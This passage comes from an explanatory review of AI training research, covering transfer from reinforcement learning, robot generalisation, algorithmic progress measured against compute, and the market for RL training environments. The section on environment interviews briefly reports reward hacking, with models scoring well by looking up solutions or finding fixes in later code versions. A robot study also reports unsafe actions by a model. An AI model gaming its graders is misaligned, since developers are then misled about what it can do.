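Ziheng Cheng and colleagues explain these mixed results by the strategies a model uses. In their mathematical model, RL changes how often a language model chooses each strategy, and the change spreads to other problems that the model represents in a similar way. For a single training problem, the formula is

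P′(s) ∝ P(s) · r(s)^c.

P(s) is the chance that the model uses strategy s on a new problem before training, and P′(s) is the chance afterwards. Training multiplied the strategy's chance on the practised problem by r(s). The exponent c measures the overlap between the model's internal representations of the two problems. The symbol ∝ means that the results still have to be rescaled to add up to 1.

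For example, suppose a model works through every case 20% of the time and relies on a remembered pattern 80% of the time. Training on a mathematics problem reverses these figures, so r is 4 for working through cases and 0.25 for the remembered pattern. If a new problem started with the same 20% and 80% and has an overlap of 0.5, the weights become

0.2 × 4^0.5 = 0.4 and 0.8 × 0.25^0.5 = 0.4.

The model now uses each strategy half the time. This helps if the new problem requires working through cases, but hurts if it requires the remembered pattern. Nothing changes if the overlap is zero.

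When a model trains on several problems, their effects multiply, so training most strengthens a strategy that works on many of them. Varied training should therefore transfer to a new task when the training problems share a strategy that also works on that task. If each kind of problem needs its own strategy, the model may learn them all without improving on other tasks.

An analysis of Qwen's answers to 240 questions gives some support to this account. After mathematics training, the average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13% of the answers used a strategy that hadn't appeared in the original model's 16 attempts at the same question, but 16 attempts are too few to show that the strategy was new to the model. The mathematical model assumes a fixed list of strategies, so it can't describe how training might create a new strategy.

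Ziheng Cheng and colleagues then extended both runs to 350 steps, nearly doubling the compute. The mathematics-only run kept improving roughly in proportion to the logarithm of compute. The run with code levelled off on MATH500, AIME and ACPBench, and on the average of the tests they tracked. On AIME 2024, a curve fitted to the first 200 steps had a ceiling of 46.6%, and the model had already reached 46.2%. By step 350 it had trained on each problem about three times. Adding code therefore helped the model reach a higher score sooner, but did not make it improve for longer.

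### One computer for many subjects

Training in a single environment can also transfer widely if it teaches a skill that many kinds of work use. In *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs*, Daixuan Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave language models a basic virtual computer where they could run commands, edit files and install software. They tested the models on mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine, long documents and instructions with strict constraints.

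Strong models generally did better with the computer than without it, and they needed no extra training. One model, asked to write three sentences of equal length that shared no words, wrote a program to count characters and search for a combination that worked. The small model Qwen3-4B did worse with the computer, averaging 26.1% across the six kinds of task compared with 29.6% without it. It took almost twice as many steps as the strong models and rarely did anything useful with them.

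The researchers then trained the small model on the computer with RL, using different material in each run. One set of general reading tasks used encyclopedias, fiction, news and other sources. In one run the model received the documents in its prompt, and in another it had to find them among the computer's files. The table shows how the model performed on the computer after training.

| Training material | Average of six kinds of task (%) | Software repair (%) |
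|---|---|---|
| None | 26.1 | 11.2 |
| Software repair | 26.3 | 17.4 |
| General reading, documents in the prompt | 31.4 | 16.2 |
| Mathematics | 34.1 | 15.2 |
| General reading, documents in files | 36.1 | 12.8 |

Training on mathematics helped nearly as much as training on the varied reading tasks. Excluding the mathematics tests, it raised the model's average score from 24.8% to 30.7%, compared with 32.6% for the reading tasks with files. Most of the gain therefore didn't depend on variety of subject. The model had learned to use the computer, and after training on the reading tasks with files it needed an average of 7 steps per task instead of 24. After training on the same reading tasks without a computer, it averaged only 28.4% when tested with one.

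Software repair is the exception. It also takes place on a computer, but practising it improved little else. A shared environment is evidently not enough for transfer if the work in it rewards specialised habits.

Some of the small model's gain also came from learning to use a computer, which it initially did poorly. Qwen3-Coder-30B, which could already use a computer well, improved only from 34.5% to 36.7% after training on the reading tasks, and most of that gain came from long documents.

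### Robots in new rooms and with new objects

Robot experiments can separate kinds of variety more clearly, because researchers can move the same task to a different room or swap the object. In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), Lin and colleagues collected more than 40,000 human demonstrations of tasks such as pouring water and arranging a computer mouse. Success in new places with new objects rose roughly as a power law with the number of training environments and objects. Once there were enough demonstrations for each environment or object, adding more made little difference. For two tasks, data that four people could collect in an afternoon gave success rates of about 90% in unfamiliar settings. But each robot program learned only one task, so the experiments did not show transfer to new tasks.

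The company Physical Intelligence extended this to household chores with its 2025 model π0.5. It trained versions on data from 3 to 104 homes and other locations, keeping the number of distinct training examples the same, and tested them in homes absent from their training data. Performance generally rose with the number of locations. With 104, it was close to that of a version trained on data from the test homes. The full model's training data also included material from other kinds of robot and the web. Removing the web data made the model worse at handling unfamiliar kinds of object, which is clearer evidence of transfer than its performance in new homes.

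In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (November 2026), Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues trained the robot policy π0.5 further with RL in simulation. Each task was to pick up one household object in one scene. The researchers trained on between 1 and 144 tasks and tested on scenes and objects left out of training. After training on a single task, the robot got worse at picking up unfamiliar objects. Training on many tasks raised its success rate by up to 58 percentage points in new scenes and 39 points with new objects.

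These gains don't measure the effect of variety alone, because the robot made 200 attempts at each task and its total practice therefore grew from 200 attempts to 28,800. A separate, fairer comparison kept the number of tasks equal. Some robots practised with one object in more and more scenes, and others with more and more objects in one scene each. Adding scenes helped sooner with unfamiliar scenes, and adding objects helped more with unfamiliar objects.

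Variety in objects was more useful than variety in scenes, however. Training on more objects eventually lifted the robot above its starting level on both tests. Training on more scenes, even 16, hardly helped with new objects. A new scene mainly changes what the robot sees, whereas a new object often needs a different grip. The robot can use the grips it has practised in a new room, but it doesn't learn new grips by seeing more rooms.

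Similarity between objects also affected transfer. The robot improved at picking up forks and knives once its training included spatulas, which need a similar grip. One version's success rate with wine bottles rose from 24% to 44% once the training tasks included soap dispensers and other bottle-like objects.

How much the robot benefited from this variety depended on the learning method. One method trained it to imitate its own successful attempts. Others trained a critic, a network that estimates how well an action will turn out, and used it to choose or improve the robot's actions. The critic-based methods generalised much better from the same tasks. But on LIBERO, a set of robot tasks that differ far more from one another, Korniak and colleagues found forgetting and no comparable gains on new tasks.

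### A language model in control of a humanoid

A November 2026 test challenges the robot studies' suggestion that a model needs practice with related movements. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), Artificial Analysis gave general-purpose language models control of a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model had five practice attempts per task and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted each task in ten new scenes, with different rooms, lighting and details. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 attempts.

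General models have also overtaken many specialised ones. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by the evaluation company Playground, reports that language models ranked first and second in the company's index of robot tests in November 2026, ahead of every dedicated robot model. Specialised training still had an advantage in some physical skills. In RoboColiseum, an October simulation test reported by the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn), four general models beat specialised robot models at following instructions and understanding space, but all four trailed a specialist at manipulation such as opening doors and pouring. In one task, a model recognised a cooking pot but held it awkwardly, and lifted it properly only after a hint to grip the handles.

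In tests from July 2026, Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they had to drive a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller that had already learned to move the robot. With the controller handling movement, the language models only had to contribute perception and planning.

Knowledge that a model uses well in text may also fail to transfer when the model controls a robot. Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, put Claude models in situations designed to expose unsafe behaviour. The models nearly always acted well when they read a description of the situation, but they often misunderstood their surroundings when they controlled a simulated robot in it. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations.

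GPT-6.2 Astra's result would be strong evidence of transfer if its training had contained no robot control, but public information doesn't establish that. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of an earlier model in the series, credits research in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, which is too general to show what tasks the model was trained on. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, connects the earlier model's skill with robots to a jump in spatial reasoning. OpenAI had shown it designing a house, a circuit board and a car transmission in 3D software, and an employee then had it paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm. Practice with 3D software could plausibly help a model judge where a robot's hand should go. But the employee worked on robotics at OpenAI, so the company had the expertise to include robot simulations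 in training as well.

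## Where the gains of frontier models came from

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish what their leading models train on, so outsiders can't vary the training and measure the effect, but they can compare models' scores with estimates of training compute. Researchers use the term "algorithmic progress" for any improvement that compute doesn't explain.

### Algorithmic progress as a saving in compute

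The usual measure of gains in training efficiency is the fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed score. Suppose one developer needs 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model that scores 70% on a test, and a year later another needs only 10²⁵. Efficiency has risen sixfold. After a second year at the same rate, training with 10²⁵ FLOP would give the same score as training with 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP using the original methods. A developer who also uses four times as much compute in the first year matches what 6 × 4 = 24 times as much compute would achieve with the old methods.

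*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this with how economists estimate productivity. They add up the growth in labour and capital, work out how much extra output it should have produced, and call the rest of the output growth productivity. A remainder like this includes the effects of everything left unmeasured, as well as any measurement errors.

Researchers were comparing gains from algorithms with gains from hardware before large language models existed. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) cites a 2013 study by Grace, which found that in several fields, including chess, Go and physics simulation, gains from better algorithms were roughly 50% to 100% as large as gains from better hardware. Grace considered these figures optimistic, partly because fast-moving problems attract more attention.

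### 38 benchmarks on one scale

Models released years apart rarely take the same tests, because old tests become too easy. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by combining 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark depends on its capability C and the benchmark's difficulty D:

score = σ(α(C − D)).

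The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and α sets how steeply the score rises with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models took both of their tests. On the resulting scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77 and GPT-5 2.65.

Ho and colleagues then related capability to training compute F:

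C = k · ln F + b.

Here k is the benefit of extra compute, and b is the quality of the training recipe. To estimate k, they needed models of different sizes that shared a recipe, and found enough data for only three families, all generations of Meta's LLaMA. The average k was 0.168, so ten times as much compute adds 0.168 × ln 10 ≈ 0.39 units of capability. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The yearly saving in compute is therefore

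exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6.

The result depends heavily on which family supplies k:

| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly gain in efficiency | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5× | 2–10× |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4× | 1–10× |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× | 7–50× |

With a smaller k, compute explains less of the improvement and the recipe explains more. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to exclude it, so their full range runs from no gain to a fiftyfold gain.

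Their figures also allow a rough division of progress between compute and everything else. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, and would have improved by about 0.3 with fixed compute. The remaining 0.25 units would require about 4.4 times as much compute each year at the average k, which is close to the fourfold yearly growth in pretraining compute that Kim and colleagues cited. On these central estimates, compute and everything else contributed about equally. But the fixed-compute gain could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, so the share that compute doesn't explain could be anywhere from just under a fifth to about nine-tenths.

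### Gains that depend on scale

The equation with k and b assumes that a better recipe saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues challenged this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). An earlier study by Ho and others had estimated that algorithms improved efficiency by more than four orders of magnitude in about ten years, while training compute grew by seven orders. Gundlach and colleagues found that only a minor share of the efficiency gains came from improvements that work equally well at every scale, and that much of the rest came from improvements that help large training runs far more than small ones. The measured rate of progress therefore also depends on which older algorithm researchers compare against.

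Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. In 2025 a company trains its best model with 10²⁵ FLOP. In 2026 it uses 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and better methods, and calculates that its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, an apparent 3.3-fold gain in efficiency. The company then tries the new methods with only 10²⁵ FLOP and finds that the old ones would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match the result. The gain at the original scale is therefore only 2.5-fold, and the rest appeared because the extra compute made the new methods more useful.

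That extra gain depends on compute and methods together, so no calculation can assign it to just one of them. Davidson thinks the distortion is small when a company measures its progress every few months, since compute doesn't grow much in between. It matters more for comparisons over ten years.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers an extreme case in which better algorithms increase capability only while a developer has enough training compute to use them. In that case, algorithmic progress could account for a large share of past gains even if compute limits further gains.

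### OpenAI's pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models back to GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued that the ability to predict text underlies most of what modern AI can do, and that developers should track it together. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4 (overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra reached 0.761, and an unreleased model 0.732.

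*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, fits two straight lines to the decline in pretraining loss. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

Steady growth in compute would normally produce smaller gains each year. Under the corrected Chinchilla law, a developer who quadruples compute and divides it well between model size and training text removes about 22% of the avoidable loss. Starting from Chinchilla's avoidable loss of 0.161, three years of fourfold increases would reduce it by 0.035, then 0.028, then 0.022. The acceleration must therefore have another cause, such as a sudden increase in compute, better methods or better data.

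Training data is a plausible cause of the gains because OpenAI measured loss on held-out text from its own codebase. A model trained on more code, or on code more like OpenAI's, would do better on this test even if it had not improved much at predicting other text. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes other problems with the test. The held-out sample is small, and OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict because each contains more text, so the loss per token can stay flat while a model improves.

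The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (Synced) reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that METR also found no comparable acceleration in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which applies Ho and colleagues' method to new models. A faster fall in loss evidently doesn't guarantee an equally fast rise in general ability.

### Models with the same pretraining loss

Anthropic responded to OpenAI's post by publishing its own loss curve. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper, objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss doesn't depend on RL, which teaches models skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems.

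The figures below, which 机器之心 reported from Kaplan's post, show how much a model's loss doesn't measure. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. Each company measured loss on its own text, so losses can be compared only between models from the same company.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
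| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o and o1 were equally good at predicting text, but o1 was far more capable, by 0.51 units on Ho and colleagues' scale. Closing that gap with pretraining alone would take about exp(0.51 / 0.168) ≈ 21 times as much compute. GPT-4.5 was larger than o3 and had a lower loss, but it scored 12 points lower on the index. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models, with GPT-4.5 as the exception.

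This is strong evidence against pretraining compute as the explanation for those gains. It doesn't show whether the new tasks or the extra compute mattered more, because RL requires its own compute and reasoning models also use far more compute when they answer a question.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best ECI score grew about 90% faster from April 2024, roughly when developers began to emphasise RL and reasoning. In a late-2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist looked at OpenAI and Anthropic separately and found that progress roughly doubled in speed at OpenAI in 2024 and at Anthropic in late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests that adopting large-scale RL for reasoning sped each company up once. A popular alternative explanation for Anthropic's speedup is that coding agents had begun to accelerate its research.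 If nostalgebraist is right, further speedups need not follow.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared four measures of progress and found acceleration in all but one, WeirdML V2, where a model gets five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI's tentative explanation is that recent RL has not focused on this kind of set-up. If so, progress would be fastest on work that resembles the training, as in the transfer experiments by Xi and colleagues, where a model improved far more in the environment it practised in than in others. But a single test is weak evidence, and the limits on attempts and tools could slow progress for other reasons.

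### Claude models below 10²⁶ FLOP

Kaplan also disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, many with considerably less. Some of these were the most capable models available at the time. According to 机器之心, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. He thought a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run.

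Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, is 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At Ho and colleagues' central rate, matching it a year later would take

5.0 × 10²⁶ / 6 ≈ 8.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

A 2026 model that advanced the frontier with less than 10²⁶ FLOP is therefore about what their estimate predicts, or slightly better. The comparison mixes progress over time with differences between companies. According to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家 (ITHome), 2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. xAI may also have used its compute less efficiently than other companies in 2025.

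backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, notes that McCandlish confirmed the totals include RL. The disclosure covers only most models, and Vladimir Nesov replied there that this leaves room for the largest, Mythos and Fable, to have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. If they did, the strongest Claude models also used the most compute.

Within the 2026 generation, larger and better pretrained models still scored higher. Claude Opus 5.5 had a loss of 0.243 and a capability score of 177.4, Fable 5.2 had 0.237 and 179.4, and an unreleased model from November had 0.225 and 186.3. Anthropic didn't publish each model's compute or training data, so readers can't tell from these figures how much of the improvement came from scale.

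### Data inside the estimates

None of these estimates separates the effects of data and methods. Ho and colleagues define a training recipe as algorithms and data together, so b rises whether a developer invents a better optimiser, removes bad web pages or adds RL environments. They also count reasoning models as an algorithmic improvement, although developers had to give those models problems to practise on. Evidence that raw compute explains only part of the progress therefore doesn't show that diversity explains the rest.

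To separate data from methods, a developer would have to combine old and new versions of each. Suppose it measured the compute needed to reach the same score in all four cases:

| | Old data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Old methods | 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| New methods | 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP |

In this invented example, new data gives a threefold saving and new methods a twofold saving, for a sixfold saving together. Historical comparisons supply only the top-left and bottom-right figures, because developers change data and methods at the same time. Those two figures would be the same if data gave a fivefold saving and methods a 1.2-fold saving, or the reverse.

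Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, thinks most algorithmic progress is really data progress. The improvement from GPT-4o to o1 partly fits this view, since the training after pretraining required many problems with answers that a grader could check. But it also required an RL method that worked at that scale. CLIP is a clearer case, because Fang and colleagues ruled out its training objective and captions as causes of its robustness and traced it to the training images.

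Other experiments show that better methods can greatly improve training on the same data. In the NanoGPT speedrun, participants compete to train a model with 124 million parameters to a fixed loss on a fixed dataset, using eight H100 chips. 4o4-ai's *Evidence on AI R&D progress from NanoGPT* reports that the record fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold improvement. The changes included a new optimiser called Muon and, later, a different attention mechanism. Because the dataset is fixed, better data can't explain any of the improvement. Some of it probably came from keeping the chips busier, which shortens training without reducing the amount of computation, and a method that helps a tiny model may do little for a large one. The regularisation and ensembles that Kim and colleagues used also improved models without any new text.

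Methods alone can therefore produce large gains, at least in small models. Millidge's view is plausible but unproven for frontier models, because the companies keep their training data secret.

Better data may not be more diverse. A developer can improve pretraining text by removing spam and duplicates, choosing more informative pages, or rewriting them more clearly, and some of these changes make the data narrower. In the German experiment described earlier, a small, information-rich collection worked better than much broader web text, which would count as data progress even though the data was less varied.

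RL data has the same ambiguity. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic runs thousands of RL environments, and Kaplan warned that intense training on even one environment with a badly designed reward could amplify unwanted behaviour. A company that repairs its graders improves its data without adding variety. To measure how much variety contributes, Anthropic would have to train one model on all its environments and another on a random tenth of them, with equal compute and equally good graders.

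### The compute needed to find better data

Kaplan still described compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Researchers need it to test new ideas, generate synthetic data and run RL, and much of this compute isn't counted in the total for a final training run. For example, a company might test 200 mixtures of training data with 10²⁴ FLOP each, then train its final model on the best mixture with 10²⁶ FLOP. The tests would use 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, twice as much as the final training run. An outsider who compares that model with an older one would attribute the improvement to algorithmic progress, although the company used compute to find the better mixture.

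Tests that use less compute aren't always reliable, because the best choice can change with scale. For example, a company that relied on short training runs like those of Sedova and colleagues would have filtered its web pages too strictly for longer runs.

Synthetic data similarly makes training compute hard to measure. If a large model writes the training text for a smaller one, C ≈ 6ND includes only the compute used to train the smaller model. Partly for this reason, Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models, which learn from other models' outputs, from their estimate. Including the compute used to generate training data can change an estimate greatly, as it did with AlphaGo Zero's self-play games.

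Compute can also increase variety directly, as when DeepMind screened XLand's generated tasks for difficulty. A developer with more compute can generate and screen more environments this way, and the resulting model's improvement would seem to come from better data.

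## Evidence on whether training environments are a bottleneck

Training environments are the bottleneck if another million dollars' worth of good ones would improve a model more than the same amount spent on compute. AI companies don't publish experiments that compare the two, but people in the industry have described what these companies pay for and what they struggle to get.

Interviews can reveal which problems people run into, but people who sell environments have a reason to call them scarce. A price shows that some buyer expected the purchase to be worth at least that much, but not how much it improved the model. Total spending is the hardest to interpret. A company may spend little on environments because it doesn't need more, or because it can't find more worth buying.

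### Interviews with builders and buyers

For an article published in early 2026, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment start-ups, leading AI developers and smaller AI labs, nine in conversation and nine in writing. Many of the interviewees sell environments.

Environments for office and web work are often copies of familiar products. A copy of Airbnb, for example, has realistic listings, prices and filters. One task might be to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city on certain dates, and the grader checks the answer. A single copy can support hundreds of tasks. A coding environment more often has only one task, because setting up another repository is fairly easy. Environments for mathematics and code came first, but interviewees expected rapid growth in those for office work, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records.

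Because a model learns nothing from a task it always fails, several interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2% to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. With a 2% success rate, the chance of seeing at least one success is

1 − 0.98⁸ ≈ 15% in 8 attempts, and 1 − 0.98⁶⁴ ≈ 73% in 64 attempts.

Hard tasks need a lot of compute before the model learns anything from them. If the model never succeeds, the task may be impossible, and to check, the builder needs a second person to solve it without seeing the answer. A developer might also discard a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. Tasks become too easy as models improve, so developers need a continuing supply of new ones.

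Interviewees' main concern about quality was reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task. It might look up the solution online or find the fix in a later version of a code repository's files. Training then reinforces the cheating. One founder said it takes many rounds of revision to make a grader robust.

Another founder called maintaining quality while increasing output the "number one bottleneck". Managing the experts who write tasks and checking their work was harder than finding them. Contractors may, for example, have a language model write their tasks. A researcher at an AI lab complained that most website copies are hastily generated and full of bugs, leaving many useless environments on the market. This complaint is harder to dismiss as a sales pitch because it came from the buyers' side.

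These problems mostly concern the quality of environments rather than their variety. A developer could have a hundred thousand sound tasks of only a few kinds. One researcher even wanted tasks that resemble one another and draw on common skills, which fits the earlier finding that training transfers best between tasks that share a strategy. The interviews are good evidence that sound environments are scarce, but weaker evidence that a lack of variety is holding models back.

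### Prices and the cost of using the tasks

Several interviewees put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000. An especially complex software task could cost $20,000, but this was rare. Kourabi and Patel (2026) reported in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, that a copy of a website often costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI had bought hundreds. At that price, three hundred copies would cost only $6 million. More faithful copies of complicated products cost much more, and one of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned about $300,000 for a copy of the messaging program Slack.

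Exclusive deals cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones. A vendor would charge roughly that much to make up for losing sales to three or four other large developers, so the higher price doesn't necessarily mean that exclusivity makes an environment more useful for training.

In September 2025, the news site The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. If the whole sum went on tasks at the usual prices, it would buy

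$1 billion / $2,000 = 500,000 tasks, or $1 billion / $200 = 5 million tasks.

Anthropic would also need compute to train on them. The best-known estimate of that cost comes from Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, written for Mechanize, a company that sells environments. They assumed that a model makes 64 attempts at each task, that each attempt takes 500,000 tokens, and that a million tokens cost $15, the price xAI then charged for output from Grok 4. One training run would therefore cost

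64 × 0.5 million tokens × $15 per million = $480 per task.

Developers reuse tasks in research and in later models. If they use each task five times, training on it costs $2,400 in total. Training on all the tasks that $1 billion buys would then cost between $1.2 billion and $12 billion.

The $2,400 estimate is uncertain because it uses a retail price, which probably includes a profit margin, and assumes attempts five times as long as those Mechanize was seeing at the time. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gave a much lower figure in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025). He guessed that a hard software task takes 100 to 1,000 attempts at $0.10 to $1 each, or $10 to $1,000 in total. The table compares the estimates for a $1 billion purchase.

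| Price per task | Tasks bought | Compute at $10 per task | Compute at $1,000 per task | Compute at $2,400 per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 5 million | $50 million | $5 billion | $12 billion |
| $2,000 | 500,000 | $5 million | $500 million | $1.2 billion |

A reader on Redwood Research's blog objected that Greenblatt's figure was 10 to 100 times too low, because a run might have 100 training steps with about 100 attempts in each, or 10,000 attempts. But a task would get that many attempts only if the model practised it at every step. In the longest mathematics and code run described earlier, Qwen3-14B-Base went through its problems about three times with 16 attempts each time, or roughly 50 attempts per problem.

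Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on compute for research and development in 2026. If each task cost $200 to buy and $2,400 in compute to train on, training on the purchased tasks would use nearly two-thirds of that budget, so compute could easily run out before the tasks did. If the purchase price were $2,000 per task, training would use about 6% of the budget, and the developer would be more likely to run out of tasks.

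Later reports gave higher figures for compute. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* says OpenAI plans to spend $32 billion on training models in 2026 and about $65 billion in 2027. According to Quartz (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company's total computing bill for 2026 would be about $50 billion. OpenAI is larger than Anthropic, so comparing Anthropic's environment budget with OpenAI's compute spending exaggerates the gap. But Anthropic also plans to spend far more on compute than on environments. According to its filing to go public, it plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute over many years (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

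### Two explanations for low spending

A simple model shows what these budgets would mean if developers could buy as much of either input as they liked at a steady price. Suppose a model's capability depends on

C^a × E^b,

where C is compute, E is the supply of good environments, and a and b measure how much each one helps. The best way to divide a budget is then in the ratio a to b. A developer that sensibly chose to spend $19 billion on compute and $1 billion on environments would have to believe that 1% more compute helps 19 times as much as 1% more environments. Even so, environments would not be a worse purchase. The last dollar spent on each would help equally, and neither would be a bottleneck.

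The conclusion changes if developers can't quickly get more good environments by spending more. A developer might want to spend $5 billion but find that, after the first billion, vendors deliver mostly buggy websites and graders that are easy to cheat. It would stop buying, even though another good environment would be worth far more than the usual price. In reply to a reader, Greenblatt gave this as a reason to expect spending on environments to be about a tenth of spending on RL compute. The industry has an established way to buy more compute but has trouble expanding the supply of environments quickly.

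The behaviour of buyers and sellers mostly fits this second explanation. One founder told Barber and Denain that the company's revenue was limited only by how fast it could produce tasks of the required quality. Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic was working with more than a dozen environment companies, was often a new vendor's first customer, and sometimes advised vendors on how to build environments. They think it wanted many competing suppliers to bring prices down. Anthropic probably would not have made this effort if it thought environments were unimportant.

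Purchases from vendors are also only part of the cost. OpenAI, xAI and others have their own staff build training material, and Barber and Denain heard that developers were moving more of this work in-house. Doing so avoids paying the vendor's margin and keeps a company's training priorities secret. Google already owns products such as Gmail, Docs and Sheets, so it doesn't have to pay anyone for copies of them.

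If supply is the constraint, however, a larger budget for buying environments won't necessarily help. The most useful spending might be on better ways to build and check them, which would lower the price of a good one.

### The case that environments limit progress

Barber and Denain say that without diverse, high-quality environments, developers risk wasting much of the compute they put into RL. They also cite the AI researcher Kevin Lu, who argued that increasing the supply of RL environments is a key challenge for continued progress. Mechanize makes the most detailed case that environments are a bottleneck, and would profit if developers accepted it. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, likened RL to language modelling before GPT-3, when developers trained models separately for each narrow task. They expected training on thousands of varied environments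 to produce models that adapt quickly to new tasks, as training on varied text had done for GPT-3.

Barnett and colleagues estimated how much material this would take by starting from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from early 2025. Its RL used about 6 × 10²³ FLOP and 600,000 mathematics problems. At five minutes each, the problems would take a person about six years of continuous work. Scaling RL a thousandfold, to 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would therefore take about 6,000 years' worth of tasks if the model repeated each one as often as R1 did. They rounded this to 10,000 years because the right amount of repetition is uncertain.

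Ten thousand years is about 88 million hours, or 11 million tasks if each would take a person eight hours. At market prices of $200 to $2,000 per task, the tasks would cost $2.2 billion to $22 billion, well above the $1 billion Anthropic reportedly discussed.

But a developer may need far less. Most 2026 Claude models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Even if all of that had gone to RL, the same ratio would require only about 1,000 years' worth of tasks, costing $220 million to $2.2 billion. The estimate also measures the amount of practice, not its variety, so 11 million tasks in one accounting program would meet it.

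Erdil and colleagues' second argument is that data and compute complement each other, so developers who spend thousands of dollars of compute on each task shouldn't economise on the task itself. Suppose half of all $200 tasks are sound, compared with 90% of $1,000 tasks, and the developer discovers the bad ones only after training on them. With $2,400 of compute per task, the cost of each sound task is

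($200 + $2,400) / 0.5 = $5,200 for the cheap kind, and ($1,000 + $2,400) / 0.9 ≈ $3,800 for the expensive kind.

The expensive tasks are the better purchase. But with only $100 of compute per task, the figures are $600 and about $1,200, and the cheap tasks are better. The argument depends heavily on the disputed cost of compute per task. It also explains why a developer would pay a high price for quality, but not why quality has to be expensive. If someone found a way to make sound tasks for $50, developers would have no reason to spend thousands.

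In August 2025, Erdil and colleagues predicted that developers would pay a few thousand dollars per task within about a year. A few months later, Barber and Denain gave a range of $200 to $2,000, which was still below the predicted price.

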